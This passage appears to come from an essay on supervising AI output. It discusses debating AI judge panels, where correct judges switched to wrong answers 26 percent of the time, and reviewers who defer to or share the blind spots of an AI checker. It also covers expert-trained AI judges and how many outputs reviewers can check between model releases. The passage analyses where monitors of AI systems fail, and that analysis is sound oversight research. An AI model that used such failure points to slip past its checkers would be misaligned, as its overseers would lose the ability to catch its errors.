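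Carro and colleagues found some support for this in their experiments. They also had panels of AI models judge the debates, after instructing some of the models to hold a mistaken belief. In panels of three copies of one model, judges who were right but outnumbered switched to the wrong answer during discussion 26 percent of the time, while those who were wrong but outnumbered switched to the right one 18 percent of the time. In panels of three that mixed models and assigned personalities, these rates were 19 and 26 percent. Discussion also raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58 to 64 percent. Enlarging a panel from three to seven did not help significantly. The variety of checkers seems to matter more than their number, although models from different companies may still learn the same mistakes from the same texts.

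People can share blind spots with AI too, if they learned the subject from it or consult the same faulty reference material. To find out whether they do, Gan and Gan suggest that an organisation test its reviewers alone, the checker alone, and both together on the same cases. The detection formula from the previous section adds up independent evidence, so if reviewers catch 50 percent of errors alone and the checker catches 80 percent alone, together they should catch about 91 percent. If together they catch only 80 percent, the reviewers are adding nothing, because they either miss the same errors as the checker or defer to it.

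Experts can also improve AI checkers. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compared an AI judge built with experts' guidance with two built without it, on tasks that included spotting bad sources in AI-written answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement with experts expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the guided judge scored 0.79 and the others 0.30 and 0.03. The comparison was preliminary, and the guided judge agreed much less closely with the experts about the overall quality of an answer's sources. But it suggests that a few experts could improve the checking of far more work than they could read. Those experts would have to keep testing the judge, because it relies on their past judgements and the sources it checks will change.

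This is a reason to think societies need some very good supervisors rather than an enormous number of them. It also complicates the Codifier's Curse, because an expert who teaches an AI judge to find bad sources may be replacing junior checkers, but she is also increasing society's ability to check.

### Training time and the pace of AI

Even if AI progress became ten times slower, the time horizon of the best systems would still double during a three-year training programme.

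Training may also be falling further behind. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes a growing "burden of knowledge" in science, as researchers must learn more and more before they can contribute. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) links this to a faster launch schedule.

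Education doesn't have to keep up with every change in AI, since knowledge of accounting or law outlasts any one model. But reviewers may have to learn how each new model tends to go wrong. If companies released a new model every six months and reviewers took three months to learn its typical errors, reviewers would be fully prepared for the current model only half the time. If new models came every three months or faster, reviewers would never be fully prepared, however good their original education was.

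Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days between models, which is between 5 and 8 percent of the length of a three-year training programme. At the recent pace, the time horizon of the best systems grows by about 46 percent in 60 days and 77 percent in 90.

The wait would be far more useful to people who are already trained. Suppose 50 experts spend it checking a new model's outputs for six hours a day, taking 15 minutes on each. In 90 days, with weekends off, they can check about 77,000 outputs. If they notice half of the faults in them, they have a 98 percent chance of finding a kind of fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. In 60 days the chance is 92 percent. For a kind of fault that occurs once in a million outputs, the chance is under 4 percent even in 90 days. A model that produces ten million outputs a day would make that mistake about ten times daily.
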